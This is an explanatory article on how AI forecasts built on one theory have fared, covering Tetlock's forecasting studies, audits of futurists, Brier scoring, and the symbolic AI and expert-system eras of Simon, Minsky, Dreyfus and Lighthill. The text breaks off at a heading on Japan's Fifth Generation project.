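# How forecasts of AI progress built on a single theory have fared

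## What a single-theory forecast is and how to score one

Since the 1950s, researchers, engineers, futurists and philosophers have published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow. Many start from one idea about what makes a machine intelligent: that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, that a machine needs enough hand-written knowledge, that intelligence depends mainly on computing power, that engineers can copy a brain, or that AI will at some point improve itself. A *single-theory forecast* rests mainly on one such explanation of what drives AI progress. An *eclectic forecast* weighs several methods, data sources or people's judgments and does not depend on any one theory.

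A forecaster can use several kinds of evidence and still depend on a single theory. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil treated biological evolution, the history of technology and the growth of computing as instances of one law of accelerating change, and derived a date from it. If the law is false, little else supports the date. This suggests that a practical way to identify a single-theory forecast is to suppose the central idea is wrong and check how much support the prediction still has.

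A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. That level is most often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do most or all human cognitive work. The *median date* is the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the level. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and the term also refers to the speed of that change.

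Forecasters define that level differently, so plotting their dates on one axis compares different events. Armstrong and colleagues mean a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance". In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would reach a 30% pass rate on a conversation test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Another forecaster wrote in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade. Yet another predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and a reader has to study the paper closely to learn what would count as one.

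### Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes

The best-known evidence on reasoning from one idea comes from politics. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for predictions that he could check later, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three outcomes (for instance, economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%), and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

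The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the number of forecasts at 28,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts it at more than 82,000. The larger number is about three times the smaller, so it probably counts each outcome an expert rated rather than each question.

Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin for these styles, *hedgehogs*, who know one big thing, and *foxes*, who know many small ones. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, he describes hedgehogs as people who work devotedly within one tradition and reach for formulaic solutions, and foxes as people who draw on many traditions and accept contradiction. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion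 to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, add that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and more likely to say "moreover" than "however".

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives scores from the book on a composite measure of accuracy. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
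| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Hedgehogs did worse than chance, foxes did slightly better, and mechanical extrapolation did better than both. But two simple rules that repeated the recent frequency of events scored −0.025 and −0.045, no better than the hedgehogs. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own specialties than outside them, whereas expertise helped foxes. According to Collins, when events surprised foxes, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

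The finding has weaknesses. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's design made random guessing look too good, because the questions were hard and the answer options were all sensible, with no absurd ones such as growth of a million percent. When foxes were asked to split a question into many detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 2.09 on average, although the total should have been 1. Hedgehogs' errors also largely cancel out, so the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. A reader with many conflicting single-theory forecasts may therefore do reasonably well by averaging them, even if each is poor.

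The study's results don't all count against single-theory forecasts, because the extrapolation rules that beat the foxes were themselves single ideas, applied without judgment. The forecasters who failed were human experts who used a favourite explanation for every question. Some AI forecasts resemble theirs, while others are closer to the extrapolation rules because they extend a measured trend.

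### Does the finding apply to AI?

The main questions in Tetlock's 2005 study resolved within one, three or five years, while forecasts of AGI often look decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out that the study had no data on such horizons. Their paper, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scores a small set of predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which ran 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.057, where zero is perfect. They had no edge in predicting changes of national borders (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Still, the contrast suggests that deep knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts over decades where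 the subject has known technical prerequisites. AI might be such a subject, but the paper did not test that.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for the research group AI Impacts, concluded that the evidence from geopolitics doesn't directly show how predictable AI is. But he thought the habits of good forecasters seemed to be general truth-finding skills, because people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a study of a later and larger tournament, supports the point about style. It followed 743 forecasters over 199 events and found that open-mindedness was among the traits that predicted accuracy. The top 2% of participants in each year of that tournament, known as *superforecasters*, have done less well on AI. They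 underestimated how fast models would improve on standard tests, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The same review notes that forecasters cannot calibrate themselves on AGI directly, a difficulty that no tournament removes. A weather forecaster sees hundreds of rainy and dry days, but AGI can arrive for the first time at most once.

Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs argued that they would be proved right over a longer period, because the big trends they saw were irreversible even if single events were hard to predict. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs disagreed with one another, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. The same argument applies to AI. If progress depends mainly on computing power, a forecast that relies on hand-written knowledge will probably fail, and vice versa.

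### Futurists with one big idea

Longer-term technology forecasts have been scored less carefully. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu tried to find out which prediction methods had worked over 10 to 50 years. To avoid picking favourites, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the predictions that were old enough, holding each to its wording. The trend analyst Patrick Dixon scored best, at 10%, followed by Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, had mostly made predictions too vague to score.

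Luu found that people who applied a few big ideas to every question did badly "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". Dixon, for example, predicted in 1998 that telephone lines would get much cheaper, which was roughly correct. He wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to catch on much faster than they did. Several futurists took Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to mean that everything good about computers would double every 18 months. Undergraduate courses at the time already taught that increases in single-processor speed would run into problems. In both cases the premise about one input was true, but the outcome also depended on things the forecasters had not studied.

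Luu needed people with good records for contrast and found none on the list, so Luu chose some from memory: the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about 50% of his 2004 predictions right; Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against wild claims; and Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s, whose internal memos foresaw the importance of the web browser. Luu admits that choosing from memory introduces bias, since people remember the predictors who turned out right, but says that Yegge's predictions stayed accurate after Luu first noticed their accuracy.

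The audit's findings about failure are thus better supported than its findings about success, but they still call for caution. Wikipedia's list favors famous people, and Tetlock had found that better-known experts predicted slightly worse, so the list may make futurism look worse than it is. The futurists with big ideas also tended to know little about the fields they wrote on and seldom reviewed their mistakes, and the audit can't show how much of the harm to their forecasts came from the big ideas and how much from these other weaknesses.

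Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judges such records less harshly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasting was hopeless, because his own case for taking advanced AI seriously relied on it. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, most of them looking 30 years ahead or more. Among predictions with a clear outcome, Arthur C. Clarke was right 47% of the time, Isaac Asimov 44% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Asimov did as well on the difficult predictions, while Heinlein got one of seventeen right. Karnofsky also cites a study of *The Year 2000*, a famous forecast by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which found that about 45% of its predictions came true. A colleague had concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, since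 they seemed to be claiming 90% or more. Karnofsky agrees, but says overconfident forecasts can still be useful, because a forecaster who is right almost half the time on hard questions gives information to readers who ignore the tone.

Luu disputes the numbers because Karnofsky left out near misses, which Luu counts as misses, and because Luu thinks many predictions Arb marked correct were too vague to grade. The first objection matters only moderately. If every ambiguous or nearly right prediction in Karnofsky's tables counted as wrong, Clarke would fall to 40%, Asimov to 35% and Heinlein to 28%, all still well above Luu's futurists. The second objection is harder to settle because it depends on how one reads each prediction.

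### When the scorekeeper is wrong

Audits also contain mistakes. Luu's has a correction notice for an error that a reader spotted. Luu found that Karnofsky had quoted 12% as the share of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 that were true. That figure came from adding up ratings by volunteers who had each rated different predictions, and Luu reads the data as showing about 3%.

A more consequential error affected a 2012 analysis of predictions about AI itself. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014 as evidence that expert judgment on AI dates is poor. Katja Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) pointed out that the dataset had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column labelled "expert authority",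 one of eight for how a person had arrived at a prediction. That column included experts who gave an intuition without reasons and laypeople who cited experts, but not experts who built a model. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the 2012 paper. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

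Predictions differed by profession. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% put AI between 10 and 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years out, compared with 8% for the AGI researchers. The data are sparse and don't show which group was more accurate. Every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, which matches part of the older picture.

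### Scoring a probability

Quarrels about near misses mostly disappear when a forecaster states a probability for a clearly defined event. The usual measure is then the *Brier score*, which came into wide use in weather forecasting. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*f* − *x*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two people give an event a 10% and a 30% chance, and it happens. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Both thought the event unlikely, but the person who said 30% was less wrong and gets the better score. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.09, and the person who said 10% would have done better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

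The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of the event is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term reflects how uncertain the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term before it is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest estimate. In the example, forecasts of 10% and 30% have the same expected score if the true chance was 20%. One event is therefore weak evidence of which person forecasts better, and a fair comparison needs many events.

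Two versions of the Brier score are in use. Tetlock and colleagues use the one above in their long-range study. Mellers and colleagues add the squared gap for the event not happening, so scores run from 0 to 2 and the example gives 1.62 and 0.98. Brier scores from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies used the same version.

### Five claims to grade

Most single-theory forecasts of AI came with no probability, only a year or a confident sentence, and so have no Brier score. A single verdict of right or wrong on the whole forecast would waste most of the evidence. The writer of *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading in old predictions, had the impression that futurists were far better at saying what would be technically possible than at saying when, and had little ability to foresee the social consequences. That is only an impression, but it is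 a reason to take a forecast apart. Most single-theory forecasts of AI contain some version of five claims:

1. **What drives progress.** This is the theory itself, for example that computing power sets the pace.
2. **How the inputs grow.** The forecaster expects computing power, hand-written rules, brain scans or research effort to increase at some rate.
3. **The order in which abilities arrive.** A forecaster may expect machines to master chess before conversation, or office work before manual work.
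4. **The date.** This is the year, or the range of years, for a stated level of ability under the forecaster's own definition.
5. **The effects.** These include what happens to jobs, to the economy, to human safety and to the speed of further AI progress.

Each claim gets one of four grades. It *held* if events matched the forecaster's wording. It *partly held* if the direction was right but the size or scope was well off, or if only some of it came true. It *failed* if events went against it. It is *open* if its time has not come, or if the evidence up to December 2026 does not decide it.

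Grading the driver separately from the result helps identify forecasts that were right by luck. Dixon predicted that software would always have bugs, and so far he has been right. But his reason was that programmers would forever be rewriting their code for new chips, which has very little to do with why software has bugs. His prediction would be graded as correct so far and his theory as wrong, and a reader deciding whether to trust his next forecast would want to know both.

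A forecast's date is graded as first published, and a revised date counts as a second forecast. When Tetlock's experts were wrong, they often said that they had nearly been right, or that they had made the right mistake. Futurists have tended to move the deadline. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with the claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

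## Symbolic AI and the promise of thinking machines within a generation

Many of the founders of AI research shared one theory of intelligence, and a few used it to predict when machines would think. In this theory, now called *symbolic AI*, thinking means manipulating symbols according to rules, much as a student solves an equation by moving terms around. A computer with the right symbols and rules would therefore think. The organisers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer.

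Armstrong and colleagues think this confidence was understandable. The organisers had long experience of turning complex problems into simple models that worked, and computers were already doing mathematics that only very skilled people had done before. Nobody had good reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

### Symbols and search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, later stated the theory precisely in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They define a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures (expressions), and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for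 general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out to be a symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim that evidence could refute, and dated the underlying idea to the mid-1950s.

They also hypothesised that a system solves problems by searching. On their account, posing a problem means supplying a test for recognising a solution and a generator for producing candidates. The system modifies one candidate after another until one passes the test. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for choosing which candidates to try. Because this method wasn't specific to any subject, progress on a logic puzzle or a chess game seemed to be progress on thinking in general.

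Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver (GPS) to demonstrate that generality. It grew out of their Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. GPS compares its current expression with the goal expression, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the operation does not apply yet, GPS sets a subgoal of making it apply. Newell and Simon called this *means-ends analysis*.

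Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses a small logic problem as an example: turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the end of a run on it. The program proceeds roughly like this:

1. R is on the wrong side, so the program swaps the two halves of the "and". It now has "(if not P, then Q) and R".
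2. The left half is an "if … then" and should be an "or". The program considers a rule that might help, finds that satisfying the rule's conditions would be no easier than a goal it already has, and drops it.
3. It tries another rule, which converts "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". It now has "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is wrong. The program swaps them, finds that the result matches the target, and stops.

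The core of GPS contained nothing about logic. For every new kind of task, a programmer had to supply the objects, the operations, the differences to look for and a table of which operations reduce which differences. In the version that Newell documented, only two kinds of task were complete: symbolic logic and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. GPS was general in its organisation, but a person still provided much of the insight into each problem.

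Search is also difficult because there are *B*<sup>*D*</sup> possible sequences of *D* steps if each step offers *B* options. The table shows how long a machine would take to check them all at a million sequences per second.

| Steps | 10 options per step | 3 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 11.6 days | half a second |
| 18 | about 32,000 years | 6.5 minutes |
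| 30 | about 32 million billion years | 6.5 years |

Researchers call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*. In the ten-option column, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. A heuristic that rules out seven options in ten helps far more, but the last row shows that it only delays the explosion. Newell and Simon made the same point, explaining that a solver can avoid search entirely only when it knows enough about a problem to have one sensible option at each step, as with a simple linear equation.

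### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech that he and Newell had prepared to the Operations Research Society of America. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. They made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | What happened | Grade for the date |
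|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Failed, by 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | AI systems did this in 2026 | Failed, by 59 years |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | There was no agreed test | Open |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Such theories led one branch of psychology by the mid-1970s | Partly held |

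The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked the chess prediction two years before it was due. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. In 1958, when the program was barely running, they had written that simulating human problem solving needed only a "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

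The economics blog post *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) points out that Deep Blue ran on vastly more powerful computers. It examined about 200 million positions per second. Newell and Simon had advised against relying on speed. They noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs sometimes explored a million, and suggested that master-level play would need about 50,000 stored patterns. Deep Blue did search, and its programmers gave it a good deal of human chess knowledge, so the theory was partly right about chess. But its designers used speed in place of much of the selectivity that Newell and Simon considered the mark of intelligence.

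The mathematical prediction took longer to come true. Around 1960 researchers were excited that a geometry program had found a "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about 300 AD. The program's author, Herbert Gelernter, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover EQP used symbolic methods to solve the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra, which was a real discovery, though a specialised one.

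The results of 2026 were much larger. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026). These systems are neural networks that learned from data rather than from handwritten heuristics. Symbolic rules still had a part, because the October proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically. In his 1957 speech, Simon had treated checking as the easy part, for which "a simple algorithm could be devised". He wanted symbolic programs to do the creative part, but trained networks did it in both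 of these results.

The music prediction is hard to grade because it does not specify which critics or how much value. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint that a competent judge found "aesthetically interesting", so on a generous reading the prediction was nearly true when he made it. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but that is not the same as acceptance by critics.

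For psychology, the best evidence comes from the forecasters, who were not neutral judges. In 1975 Newell and Simon said that information processing was the leading point of view in cognitive psychology, and that symbol-manipulation models dominated research on problem solving and long-term memory. This claim falls well short of covering most theories in psychology. Still, critics of symbolic AI's other results agreed that the field had changed how psychologists built theories.

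### Simon in 1960 and Minsky in 1967

The later forecasts covered much more than four tasks. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, thinks people exaggerate this forecast. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in flexible manual work on rough terrain, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

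That defence is only partly convincing. A person can have a comparative advantage in a task that a machine does better, because comparative advantage concerns who should do a job when each side's time is limited. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from the work people would keep "economically", so his sentence about any work seems to be meant literally. Machines had not reached that point by 1980, the date he gave. His forecast of which jobs would resist automation was more accurate, since in 2026 AI systems were much further along in mathematics and programming than in rough manual work. It held only partly, however, because he also expected people to keep some problem solving.

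Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so the forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997, but it did not.

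At a 1961 panel, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 computer could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Armstrong and colleagues argue that anyone who thought a machine like the IBM 701, whose memory held 73,728 bits, could be intelligent was assuming that most of the human brain's processing was wasted. The founders thought that programming ideas were the scarce input and that hardware was nearly adequate. They were wrong, because both the chess and the mathematical results depended on enormously more computation.

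Minsky's most famous forecast may not be his. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser collected reasons for doubting it:

- Minsky denied having said it as soon as the article appeared, and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".
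- Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.
- Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

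The denial is not conclusive. Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that AI might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. The safest course is to leave out the *Life* quotation and judge Minsky by his 1967 book, whose forecast was badly wrong.

### What other researchers thought

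Simon and Minsky were not typical. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". The answers, as Muehlhauser reports them, were:

| Expected arrival | Share of respondents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | by 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
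| In more than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The 27% who expected human-level AI within twenty years were wrong, and so, on most definitions, were the 32% who chose the middle period. The median answer fell in that middle period, at about 2014 if the answers within it were spread evenly. The respondents gave no confidence levels, so we can't compute a Brier score. About three quarters of them thought human-level AI was more than twenty years off, only five years after Minsky had promised it within a generation.

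The survey's answers may have been more cautious because the field had already had several public failures by 1972. But some people had doubts earlier. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs heard McCarthy and Minsky make their case and replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no date, so the forecasts that people still quote probably come from the most optimistic researchers. He guesses, admittedly in hindsight, that he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after talking to them for a few hours, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than forty hours of study.

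### Dreyfus's rival theory

Dreyfus had a single theory of his own, that human intelligence rests on skill, which people acquire by living and acting in the world and cannot turn into a list of rules. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he held that expertise depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes. Brey (2001) reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon headed there, and that he concluded they were on completely the wrong track.

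He named three abilities he thought programmers could not reproduce. *Fringe consciousness* is the vague awareness of a whole situation that lets a chess player notice the part of the board that matters without checking every piece. *Essence/accident discrimination* is seeing which features of a problem are important, where a program would use trial and error. *Ambiguity tolerance* is understanding a sentence from its context without listing everything it could mean. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that only two could do without these abilities, and that significant progress in the other two would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only prototype was the human brain.

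Dreyfus's short-term predictions were good. He saw a pattern of early success, big claims and unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and he expected it to continue. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade before he wrote. In 1966 an official committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered finding "explosive growth" when he arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, and seeing a few years later that the methods in the early demonstrations did not work on larger problems. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, Muehlhauser judged its arguments largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected to find them poor.

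Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers. He suggested that the boundary of what they could do "may be near", and concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. By 1972, chess programs played at the level of experienced amateurs. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues observed, digital machines had beaten the best human players at chess and at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of ambiguous language. Since then, language models running on digital chips have learned to handle context and ambiguity in ordinary conversation, which Dreyfus thought such machines could not do.

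Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably, arguing that he used "digital computer" loosely and usually meant a computer that followed hand-written symbolic rules. On that reading Dreyfus was nearly right, because today's systems acquire their abilities from examples. But Dreyfus also wrote that the long-run hope lay in "non-digital automata", which is hard to reconcile with this reading. The fairest grade for his account of what drives progress is *partly held*, because he identified what was wrong with hand-written rules but did not foresee that people would find another way to use digital computers.

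Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth organiser, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which no single component had an easily described function and groups of components did the work together. Neural networks operate in much this way, though Shannon thought such a machine might require a new type of computer. In 1963 he compared logical, heuristic and brain-like approaches. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from neural models in that time. He put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came. His forecast was more eclectic than Minsky's or Dreyfus's and has aged better, although it was somewhat too hopeful about heuristics.

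### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research. His survey, which took him two months, opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, which he identified with building robots. He found respectable, if disappointing, progress in the first two and very little in the third.

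Lighthill's explanation was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. General methods broke down as soon as a problem had many elements. Programs did well only when programmers gave them a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow domain, and Lighthill argued that the intelligence then belonged to the programmers. His test case was chess, where the best programs after about 25 years played at the level of English county club players. The programs contributed speed in looking a few moves ahead, but human players supplied the formula for judging the resulting positions.

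Lighthill's argument threatened the theory more directly than Dreyfus's did, because it did not depend on a view about human consciousness. Lighthill accepted that a machine could search and asked how the amount of computation would grow. McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were usually meant to reduce it. He also complained that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's scientific aim of studying the structure of information and problem solving, regardless of which machine or animal did the solving. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar objection in Lighthill's report itself, saying that the "B" Lighthill used for the bridge should stand for basic research.

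McCarthy conceded, however, that now and then someone invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the relevant knowledge, and he gave GPS as an example. Belief in that scheme had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when. If the inventors had been right about the scheme, he wrote, the predictions might have come true, "but regrettably they were mistaken". McCarthy himself bet the chess master David Levy £250 that chess programs would get well past the amateur level by 1978, and lost.

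Lighthill's forecasts for the following 25 years had mixed results. He reported that students of the subject generally concluded that no highly general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the 20th century. That was correct. The respected scientists who wrote to him in 1972 about an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence arriving in the 1980s were wrong. He declined to speculate beyond 2000, so the general-purpose language models of the 2020s do not count against him. But he thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s neural networks were reading millions of handwritten bank cheques a day. His prediction that AI would break up into automation and brain science was also wrong.

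The Lighthill report led the British academic establishment, including the body that funded the work, to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Newell spent much of his later career on the weaknesses Lighthill had described. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he concentrated on the inflexibility that kept GPS and the chess program from growing into a general theory of the mind.

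Other researchers drew a more practical lesson from the same evidence, that programs could succeed if they were given enough knowledge of a subject. Lighthill had praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory readings, and credited its success to the detailed chemistry its programmers had put into it. In the 1980s companies built many such programs, called expert systems, and some researchers began to argue that general intelligence could also be achieved by writing down enough knowledge.

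## Hand-coded knowledge: Cyc and the Fifth Generation project

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued for knowledge over general search. Under their Knowledge Principle, a program does a complex task well mainly because of the specific facts, concepts and rules of thumb it has about that task. They also proposed that programmers already understood methods of reasoning well enough, so the bottleneck was knowledge.

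Their best evidence was DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had praised and Edward Feigenbaum had helped build. In one typical problem, the program had to find how the atoms in C₂₀H₄₃N fit together. Each added source of knowledge cut the number of candidate structures.

| Knowledge added | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 |
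| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 |
| Chemical first principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

First principles removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates, whereas the rules for interpreting one instrument's data removed all but one.

### How expert systems used their rules

An expert system stores its knowledge as if/then rules, separately from the simple program that applies them. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, had a rule that was roughly "if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*". MYCIN worked backwards from conclusions to conditions. To identify an organism, it found the rules that ended in an identification and checked their conditions one at a time. For each condition,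 it looked for another rule that could establish it or prompted the doctor for the information. Afterwards it could display the chain of rules it had used.

R1, which configured customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, started from the order and applied whichever rules fitted until none did. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought such systems were practical because many useful jobs are narrow. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules could bring a program to the level of a typical practitioner, and that as many again would take it much of the way to full expertise.

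Expert systems succeeded commercially. According to standard textbook figures that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving Digital about $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The claim that specific knowledge produces skill at a narrow task therefore held.

Few people at the time took this success as a sign that human-level AI was near. Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power. Researchers on a 1984 panel were already warning of an "AI winter", a collapse of interest after inflated hopes, and interest fell sharply a few years later.

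### Japan's Fifth Generation project

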